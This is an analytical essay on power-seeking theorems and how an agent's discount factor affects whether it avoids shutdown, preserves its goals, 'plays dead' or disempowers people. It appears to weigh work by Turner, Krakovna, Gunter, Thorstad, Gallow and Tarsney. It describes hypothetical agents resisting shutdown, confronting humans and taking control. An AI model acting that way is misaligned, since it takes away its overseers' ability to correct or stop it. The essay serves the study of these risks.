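Even an agent that tries to do as badly as possible usually survives, because the worst outcome is more often a fruit than the ghost. The theorem also covers choosing the best of several randomly drawn outcomes, and *quantilising*, or choosing at random from the top fraction of outcomes. It does not cover a procedure that always picks the ghost, because changing the utilities does not change what that procedure picks.

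Turner and Tadepalli state that two-thirds of the arrangements strictly favour survival under all four rules in the table. Their own figures contradict this for satisficing, which strictly favours survival in one-third of the arrangements and gives even odds in the rest. The theorem still holds, because no arrangement favours the ghost.

### Where the discount factor enters

The definition of retargetability doesn't include γ. But in an MDP, the outcomes are the visit distributions that the agent can bring about, and changing γ changes these distributions and therefore which rearrangements work.

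For the optimal four-state robot, swapping the rewards of shutdown and the desk turns any reward function that favors shutdown into one that favors entering the room, at every γ between 0 and 1. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and the window fails to do this for some near-ties. The theorem therefore guarantees that the robot enters the room for at least half of the reward functions that give it a strict preference. If only average reward matters, both swaps work and the guarantee rises to two-thirds. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the probability that the robot enters the room is 1/2 + γ/6, which lies between the two guarantees.

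A noisy agent can respond to γ quite differently from an optimal one. One example is a Boltzmann agent at the fork that has a fixed amount of randomness and chooses among the five complete routes to a terminal state. When γ is close to 0, the routes have almost the same discounted total, so the agent picks among them almost uniformly. It goes to A about 60% of the time, because three of the five routes go that way. An optimal agent with the same γ goes to A for only about half of reward functions, so short-sightedness removes its preference for more options but not the noisy agent's.

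The result depends on the agent choosing among complete routes. If it made each move at random, it would go to A half the time. Turner and Tadepalli similarly distinguish turning a steering wheel at random from driving to a randomly chosen destination.

They also conjecture that a procedure that gradually approaches optimal behaviour will show the same tendencies after a finite time. In value iteration, for example, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so reducing that error a hundredfold takes at most 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 but up to 459 at γ = 0.99. If the conjecture is true, a patient agent may need much more computation before the tendencies appear.

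### Learning to leave the first room

The first learning agent Turner and Tadepalli consider tries five actions, estimates the reward of each, and then always takes the one with the highest estimate. If it explores enough, it almost certainly finds the best action. Swapping the best action's reward with another's then changes what the agent learns to do. Each action has four alternatives, so *n* is 4. The rewards are immediate, so γ has no role.

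Their larger example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure in a temple full of traps. They suppose the agent receives a reward only for what is on the screen at step 1,000. Far more screens are possible if the agent leaves the first room, so for most reward functions, an agent that perfectly maximises this reward leaves the room.

The analysis of trained agents uses a simpler reward that gives fixed values to keys, swords, torches and amulets. The first room contains only a key. If a learning algorithm can explore the next few rooms and find a sword, swapping the values of keys and swords can make the trained agent leave the first room. An agent that can reach any of the four items and maximises the reward leaves under at least three times as many value assignments as it stays.

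DQN, a deep learning algorithm from 2015, is a counterexample. In published experiments it scored zero in this game, which means it never picked up even the first key. It would therefore never encounter the item rewards, so changing them could not make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli infer this from the published scores and did not train any agents themselves. They speculate that better learning algorithms will be more retargetable, because such algorithms can find and learn to reach more outcomes.

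In this example, every reward arrives at step 1,000, so discounting multiplies them all by the same amount and would not change an optimal agent's ranking of outcomes. But γ could change what a real algorithm learns. The final reward has a weight of 0.37 at γ = 0.999 and 0.00004 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9 the weight is about 10⁻⁴⁶, which rounds to zero in the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks, so an algorithm using that arithmetic could not respond if designers moved the reward.

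### Goals that fit the training data

Designers don't choose reward functions at random, so a count over all possible rewards may be a poor guide to any particular system. Krakovna and Kramar instead count the goals an agent could have learned from a single training run. Their *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the agent's action in each training state has the highest expected reward.

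"Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents" uses the game CoinRun to illustrate how different goals can be consistent with the same training rewards. During training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so an agent that learned to reach the coin would behave exactly like one that learned to reach the end of the level. Their behavior differs only when someone moves the coin. In earlier experiments that did this, the trained agent ignored the coin and ran to the end.

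Their theorem places the agent in a new state where it can either shut down or do something else. The shutdown state and every other state within reach are also new. The proof has four steps:

1. Training says nothing about the rewards of the new states, so any rearrangement of those rewards is still compatible with training.
2. Suppose the agent has learned a goal for which shutting down is best. By the earlier argument, swapping the shutdown reward with that of any recurrent state whose discounted visit count is above 1 makes surviving better.
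3. Before the swap, shutdown has a higher reward than any such recurrent state. Each swap moves this high reward to a different place, so different swaps never produce the same goal.
4. If *n* recurrent states qualify, Turner and Tadepalli's theorem applies with *n* rearrangements. At least *n*/(*n*+1) of the goals with a strict preference therefore favour avoiding shutdown.

Visit counts rise with γ, so *n* grows until the visit count of every reachable recurrent state has passed the threshold. In the earlier corridor with 100 stopping places, this happens at γ = 0.966, and raising γ further does not improve the guarantee.

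### How much depends on the assumptions

The agent in this theorem is still optimal, but for a goal it learned rather than the one its designers rewarded. If training produces a collection of habits that don't add up to a goal, the theorem does not apply. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) raises the related problem that an agent may care about its own actions as well as their consequences, and might, for example, be averse to seeking power. If aversion is as likely as attraction, agents that care about their own actions might still seek power more often than not, but their behaviour would be harder to predict.

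Applying the theorem also requires a value for the learned agent's γ, which may differ from the one used in the training algorithm. Behaviour in training may not reveal this value, because an impatient agent can have the same optimal policy as a patient agent with different rewards. A designer who only watched the four-state robot walk to the window could not tell whether it was patient or impatient, but a patient robot and an impatient one might act differently in a new place.

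Krakovna and Kramar assume that every compatible goal is equally likely. Real training might favour some, such as goals that treat a new off switch like the familiar ones. Suppose each goal that favours shutdown is ten times as likely as each goal that favours survival. In the 100-place corridor, the guaranteed probability of avoiding shutdown then falls from 50% to 9% at γ = 0.5, from 96% to 69% at γ = 0.9, and from 99% to 91% at γ = 0.99. A high γ can therefore outweigh a moderate bias towards shutdown if enough states are within reach, but a strong enough bias would still reverse the conclusion.

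The swap also requires rewards that are never negative, since patience favours shutdown when an agent faces endless losses.

The assumption about paths between old and new states is harder to assess. The theorem assumes that no path leads from the new state back to the training states. With non-negative rewards, a one-way path back would only give the agent more reason to survive. But the first step of the proof also requires that no path leads from the training states to the new ones.

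Suppose that during training a robot always stayed at a desk, where it received a reward of 1 per step, although it could have left for a new site 100 steps away. Staying is optimal if the robot's goal gives a single reward of 5 for shutting down at the new site and nothing for anything else there. Now swap the shutdown reward with that of a place at the new site where the robot can remain, so that it would receive 5 for every step it spends there. At γ = 0.99, walking to that place is worth about 183 and staying at the desk only 99. A robot with the swapped goal would have left during training, so that goal is incompatible with what the robot did.

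At γ = 0.9 the same swap causes no problem, because the distant reward is worth almost nothing when discounted back to the desk. On a map like this, greater patience lets more states pass the visit-count threshold, but it also means the robot's behaviour in training rules out more goals. The proof avoids this difficulty if the robot could not have reached the new site during training, for instance because its owners moved it there afterwards.

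### Whether an agent that shuts down will keep doing so

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, start from the opposite case, an agent that shuts down in one environment, and ask whether it will also shut down in a slightly different one.

For nearly optimal agents, "Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents" calls an MDP safe if every policy within some margin ε of optimal reaches shutdown in at most N steps on average from any starting state. The paper proves that any sufficiently similar MDP with the same γ is also safe, with at most N + 1 steps and a margin of ε/2. Similarity depends on the immediate rewards and on where each action leads, and the weight on later differences must be at least γ. For a patient agent, two environments are therefore similar only if their long-run consequences are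 similar.

They suggest that the theorem could help with goals that encourage shutdown because of "a high discount rate", by which they mean a low γ. But a low γ is not enough to meet their condition. With rewards of 3 at the window and 1 in shutdown, the four-state robot shuts down from the start state at γ = 0.2. If it starts at the window, it stays there forever, so its map isn't safe by their definition. A better candidate is an agent that Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter described in 2016, whose rewards are all negative except for a reward of 0 after shutdown. It shuts down as soon as it can but is of little use.

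The theorem requires that no other state closely resembles shutdown. Otherwise the agent may "play dead". In Gunter and colleagues' example, a new state looks almost exactly like shutdown but gives the agent a tiny chance of escape at each step. A more patient agent gives more weight to an eventual escape, so the chance must be smaller for the two states to remain similar. With four states and a margin of 0.1, their construction requires an escape chance below 1 in 4,000 per step at γ = 0.9, and below 1 in 40,000 at γ = 0.99. They describe this as deceptive behaviour, but their construction redirects every route to shutdown into the new state. No policy could shut down there, so the example doesn't show an agent choosing to play dead instead of shutting down.

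Even where the theorem applies, an agent may resist for a while before it shuts down. Gunter and colleagues also point out that adding a small chance of shutdown to every step makes any MDP count as safe if N is large enough, though few would accept this as a solution.

Their other result concerns a fixed policy, such as a language model that chooses its next word in the same way wherever it runs. It needs neither a reward function nor γ, and measures safety as the probability of eventually shutting down. For small enough changes to the environment, this probability falls by less than the size of the change multiplied by

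(number of shutdown states) × 1/(1−λ) × (1 + 1/(1−λ)).

Here λ measures how slowly the agent leaves the states from which it could still reach shutdown. With one shutdown state, the multiplier is 110 at λ = 0.9 and 10,100 at λ = 0.99. For a change of size 0.0001, the bound limits the fall in the probability of shutdown to at most about 1 percentage point at λ = 0.9, but sets no limit at λ = 0.99. The guarantee is therefore weak for agents that run for a long time before they shut down, whatever γ their designers used in training. Gunter and colleagues add that more capable models may be better at telling a test from real use, which would make the two environments less similar to the model.

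### Varying γ in training

Turner and Tadepalli, Krakovna and Kramar, and Gunter and colleagues rely on mathematical arguments and do not report training agents at different values of γ. An experiment could train many agents on the same task at several discount factors, place them at a new site with an off switch, and count how many avoid the switch. If the site were like the 100-place corridor, researchers could compare these counts with the minimum that Krakovna and Kramar's theorem guarantees at each γ.

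The main difficulty would be that γ also affects how well an agent learns. An agent trained at γ = 0.5 might shut down because it gives little weight to the reward at the far end of the corridor, or because it never learned to get there. Researchers could separate these explanations by first checking that every agent can reach the far end when the reward there is large enough.

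## From patience to danger: the argument premise by premise

People often cite the power-seeking theorems as evidence that advanced AI systems would take power from humans. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, counts this among the two main arguments that AI threatens humanity's survival. Getting from the theorems to that conclusion takes four premises:

1. Advanced agents will give the far future almost as much weight as the present.
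2. We can treat their goals as random draws from an orbit, or from another distribution that favours no outcome in advance.
3. Real environments have the structure that the theorems require.
4. An agent that avoids shutdown and keeps its options open will end up taking power from people.

All four are claims about real systems, so the theorems can't prove them.

### Patience, training and long tasks

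The first premise is about how much weight the agent's own goal gives to the future. Neither the γ in the training algorithm nor the length of the tasks the agent can complete settles this.

In training, γ controls how much credit an action gets for rewards that arrive later. An action gets no credit for anything that happens after the episode ends. Suppose a company trains an assistant at γ = 1 in episodes that last one hour. Rewards at any point in the hour count in full, but nothing that happens the next day affects what the assistant learns. The assistant might still come to care about next year, but the high γ is no particular reason to expect that.

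Training at a low γ doesn't guarantee a short-sighted goal either. Suppose a forester scores each planting plan as soon as the system proposes it, giving the highest scores to plans that will produce good timber in 80 years. Even at γ = 0.01, the system can learn to choose plans for their effects 80 years later, because each score arrives immediately.

The length of the tasks a system can complete shows its abilities, not its goals. A robot that earns a small reward for every metre of a marked route will finish a route of 10,000 steps even at γ = 0.5. A system that fails at ten-minute tasks could still have a goal for the next century, though it would be bad at pursuing it.

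Some goals have a time preference that no discount factor describes. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or improving its own mind would only delay the delivery.

Other goals have a deadline. In Saklakov's model, an agent that faces a 1% risk of shutdown per step, and would lose only one step's reward by confronting humans, confronts them when γ is above 0.909. A new calculation from the same model shows that if the agent instead gives equal weight to every step before a deadline and none to later ones, it confronts humans only when at least 15 steps remain, counting the present one.

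For language models, the time horizon may come from the user. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney describes "language agents", in which a person states an objective in ordinary language, the model makes a plan, and the surrounding software carries it out. The same model might book a table for tonight for one person and plan a pension for another, so it may not have a single discount factor.

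A simple test would offer a model $100 today or a larger sum in a year. If it were indifferent between $100 now and $120 later, its answers would imply a discount rate of 20% a year, or γ ≈ 0.83. But the model might be repeating what people usually say about money, or advising the user. A more relevant experiment would let the model give up progress on its current task for a result that arrives after the task ends, and vary the delay.

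Developers have a reason to want patient agents because, as Thornley noted, an agent that neglects the future is less useful. The first premise is therefore plausible for agents that people build or instruct to pursue distant results, but it doesn't follow for every system that can work for a long time.

### Goals that nobody drew at random

Of the premises, people who build AI systems are most likely to reject the second, because they choose what to reward. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some members of an orbit may be more likely in practice than others, although their definition of "most" counts each member once. They also point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

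Thorstad objects to the counting itself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers describes someone who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to his options raises the share of rearrangements that make some crime the best choice from half to three-quarters, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime.

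The example is persuasive about Thorstad because we know a lot about how people come to have their values, but we know less about how training shapes an AI system's goals. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem about learned goals relies less on this ignorance because it counts only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training. That answers part of the objection, but they still have to assume how likely each remaining goal is.

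Tarsney argues that the argument for danger doesn't need a high probability. Even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about. He doesn't claim that real goals are random or close to it. But someone who rejects the argument because real goals aren't random also needs evidence that training makes dangerous goals rare.

### What random goals would predict

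Gallow grants the second premise for the sake of argument, although he thinks it is fair to object that training an agent for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task. He then asks what a superintelligent agent called Sia would do if her desires were random. If she makes a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences, she is equally likely to prefer either. With three acts, she has at least a 25% chance of choosing each one, provided that she may also care about how an outcome comes about.

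These results are consistent with the four-state robot's preference for entering the room. The robot faces another choice once inside, so it compares shutdown with the better of two places. Gallow finds three tendencies when he looks at choices more generally.

One tendency is to leave less to chance. A gamble averages over several outcomes, so it is less likely to be the best or worst option than an act with a certain outcome, which Sia may love or hate. In Gallow's example with three acts, the chances of being best are 38%, 33% and 29%. It isn't clear that this tendency favours seeking power, since technological progress and self-improvement can make the future harder to predict.

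Sia also tends to preserve her desires. In Gallow's example, she can keep them and later choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. Keeping them leaves two possible outcomes, while changing them leaves only one. If her desires for the three outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, she keeps her current desires with probability 2/3.

A desire to preserve her goals could give Sia a reason to resist shutdown if people wanted to switch her off to change them. Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of things that most agents would pursue. But Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

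The tendency closest to the power-seeking theorems is a preference for choices that allow more choices later. Gallow illustrates it with a game. Each day, Sia is offered a different prize and can either take it and end the game or wait. With five equally promising prizes, she takes the first only one time in five.

Gallow's model has no discount factor, because Sia's desires are about entire histories of the world. The table is for a version of the game with a discount factor, γ. Each prize is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, Sia knows all five values from the start, and each day of waiting multiplies a prize's value by γ. The probabilities in the table are new calculations.

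| Discount factor γ per day | Probability of taking the first prize |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 0.99 | 22% |
| 0.9 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 73% |

At γ = 0.5, Sia usually ends the game on the first day. Her goals are as random as before, so the second premise can be true without the behaviour it is supposed to predict.

A preference for more choices is also different from a preference for survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and then face the same choice again if she survives. With up to ten rounds, there are eleven plans, and ten of them begin with pulling the trigger. If Sia is equally likely to adopt each plan and sticks to it, she plays the first round 91% of the time.

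### Turner's cautions

Turner had doubts about how people would use the theorems before the first paper appeared at NeurIPS. On AXRP in 2021, he called maximising an objective "an unnatural or improper frame" for producing the properties people want from advanced AI. He was describing a system that surveys all the outcomes it could bring about and picks the best one by a rule.

He later came to think that the 2021 paper relies heavily on the mistaken assumption that training produces a system that tries to get reward. He thinks that his 2022 paper with Tadepalli relies on it less, and that its results are still informative about the default incentives of decision-makers that care about outcomes, such as how many diamonds exist.

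In his memo *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner says that the field of AI alignment is partly "founded on fundamentally confused ideas". The memo mainly criticizes the use of counting arguments to predict deceptive AI. Those arguments are separate from the power-seeking theorems, but they require a similar step, from how many possible systems have a property to how likely training is to produce a system with that property.

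The theorems describe what follows if a system chooses by comparing outcomes. Turner doesn't reject the mathematics, but he doubts that comparing outcomes is a good description of how systems trained by reinforcement learning choose. Changing the discount factor wouldn't answer that doubt, because the agent would still be comparing outcomes, only with different weights.

### Environments that almost match

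Turner and colleagues give some reasons to expect the third premise to hold. Many environments repeat themselves. For instance, if a robot can go to any of three similar rooms, its options in one room closely match its options in another. They also think irreversible choices fairly often separate a larger set of long-run options from a smaller one.

But their theorem about average reward requires the long-run options on one side of a choice to match some of those on the other, and they admit that irregular randomness can make such a match hard to find. Suppose a robot can only shut down permanently or stay at a desk. If it stays, it sometimes slips, and in the long run it spends 1% of its time on the floor. If the rewards are 1 for shutdown, 0.995 for the desk and 0 for the floor, shutdown has the higher average, 1 against about 0.985. If we swap the rewards of shutdown and the desk, shutdown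 still has the higher average, 0.995 against 0.99.

Greater patience can't fix this, since the example already uses average reward, the γ = 1 case. But the failure is small. If the three rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown is optimal both before and after the swap for only about 1 in 300 reward functions. Turner and colleagues hoped that later work would extend their results to sets of options that are "almost similar".

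A second gap is that the agent in the theorems always knows its current state. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks aren't like this. The usual remedy of treating the agent's beliefs about its state as the state doesn't work here, because an agent can have infinitely many different beliefs and the 2021 theorems cover only finitely many states. Turner and Tadepalli later dropped the requirement that the agent see everything, but assumed instead that its decision procedure is retargetable.

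Thorstad raises a more basic problem about what should count as a separate state. In his "Dreamland" example, an agent can enter a large group of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, and move freely among them but never leave. If there are enough of these states, the symmetry argument that holds at every discount factor implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland.

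We can add Dreamland to the robot's map by replacing shutdown with 98 dream states. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the probability that entering Dreamland is optimal is close to 50% when γ is near 0, about 70% at γ = 0.5, and 98% as γ approaches 1. So if the theorems predict real behaviour, people could keep a patient AI system harmless by giving it access to enough dream states.

That seems absurd, because a real agent would probably value all the ways of counting sheep about equally. Thorstad replies that anyone who says this has given up the kind of reasoning that made shutdown look unlikely. A better reply is that states should count separately only if the agent's goal distinguishes between them. An agent that wants paperclips may distinguish many outcomes in the outside world but only one in Dreamland. But this requires knowing something about the agent's goals, which the second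 premise was supposed to make unnecessary.

### From staying on to taking over

The fourth premise needs an explanation of why an agent with more options would leave people with fewer. A robot that enters a room instead of shutting down, for example, keeps more options without taking anything from anyone.

Turner and colleagues say they haven't proved this. They "conjecture" that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the ...", and they say they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why POWER-seeking agents tend to disempower others. Thorstad objects that they suggest the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources "without extended argument". Since they call the claim a conjecture, his criticism applies most strongly to anyone who cites it as a result.

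Thorstad considers two ways to fill the gap. The first is that an agent needs resources to keep its options open, and people might use those resources to restrict it. He replies, following Gallow, that getting rid of people could also remove options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with. The second is that the theorems already show agents seeking power. But power in the theorems means being in a good position to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want that position in order to save the whales, for example.

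He also distinguishes between finding something useful and being willing to do anything for it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other people and the law. Gallow similarly says that he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money. For the argument to work, an agent must want power so much that it would be willing to permanently disempower humanity to get it.

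How much patience this takes depends on how the agent's goal includes concern for people. As with the penalties in Saklakov's model, a patient enough agent will accept a one-off loss, but a large enough loss at every later step deters it at any γ.

### Tarsney's defence

Tarsney wrote partly in response to an earlier paper by Thorstad, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Tarsney defends the claim that power is useful for most goals, using a model in which an agent makes a finite series of choices. The agent has preferences only about the final outcome, however long it takes to reach, so the model has no discount factor.

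Tarsney describes a position by the set of probability distributions over final outcomes that the agent could bring about from there. If one position offers every option that another does and more, an agent with random preferences is more likely to choose it. If it also lets the agent improve on each of the other position's options, in whatever direction the agent prefers, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Tarsney thinks survival usually meets at least the weaker condition, since a living agent could do nothing and get roughly the outcome that would follow its death.

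Most real choices involve giving up some options to get others, so how an agent ranks two positions can depend on its goals. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. In another, it can give any one outcome a probability of 1/2 and the rest 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first position, where it can avoid that outcome completely. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance of getting it is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents tend to choose.

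His results are most informative when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning it could bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Suppose the agent's best possible outcome is worth 1 and its worst is worth 0. If it expects 0.6 without seeking power, it will accept up to a 40% chance of the worst outcome to try for absolute power. If it already expects 0.95, it will accept only 5%. He thinks the theorems may be of little use for predicting what an agent will do in a world where many agents keep each other from dominating.

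Tarsney leaves open whether one agent's power comes at another's expense. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they'd accept any topping another suggested. In his sense, each has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, he thinks gaining power must at least partly involve taking it from others.

This makes the fourth premise more plausible for an agent that could dominate, wants something people would oppose, and gives people's interests little weight. Harris's two-agent experiments suggest that patience can matter here too, but they don't show what an agent with a particular goal would do.

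### What a lower discount factor would change

If an agent's goal has a low discount factor, the first premise is false for that agent. Lowering γ in training makes the premise false only if the learned goal also becomes short-sighted. A low discount factor also weakens the fourth premise, because taking power often means giving up some reward now for more later. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.6 per step under human control. It could instead spend 100 steps taking control, with no reward during that time, and then get 1 per step forever. Taking control is worthwhile only if γ is above about 0.995. But if the agent could keep getting 0.6 per step while taking control, any γ above 0 would be enough.

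A lower discount factor doesn't solve the problems that the other two premises raise. It doesn't make a bad goal good, or make randomly drawn goals a better model of the goals that training produces. It also doesn't let an agent see its whole environment or make the environment's randomness more regular.

Impatience can even make a bad goal more dangerous. Thorstad discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The system gives everyone several kinds of tumour because this is the fastest way to test its drugs.

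When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, whether it would do this, it refused and said that its aim would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. He sees this as a sign that language models can understand what people mean even when the stated goal is incomplete. The answer suggests that the model could recognize that the plan was wrong, but it is much weaker evidence about what an agent would do during weeks of unsupervised work.

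In Russell's example, the system chooses a harmful plan because it's faster, and would do so even if it placed no value on power or its own survival. Safer trials would take longer, so giving less weight to later cures would only make the harmful plan more attractive.
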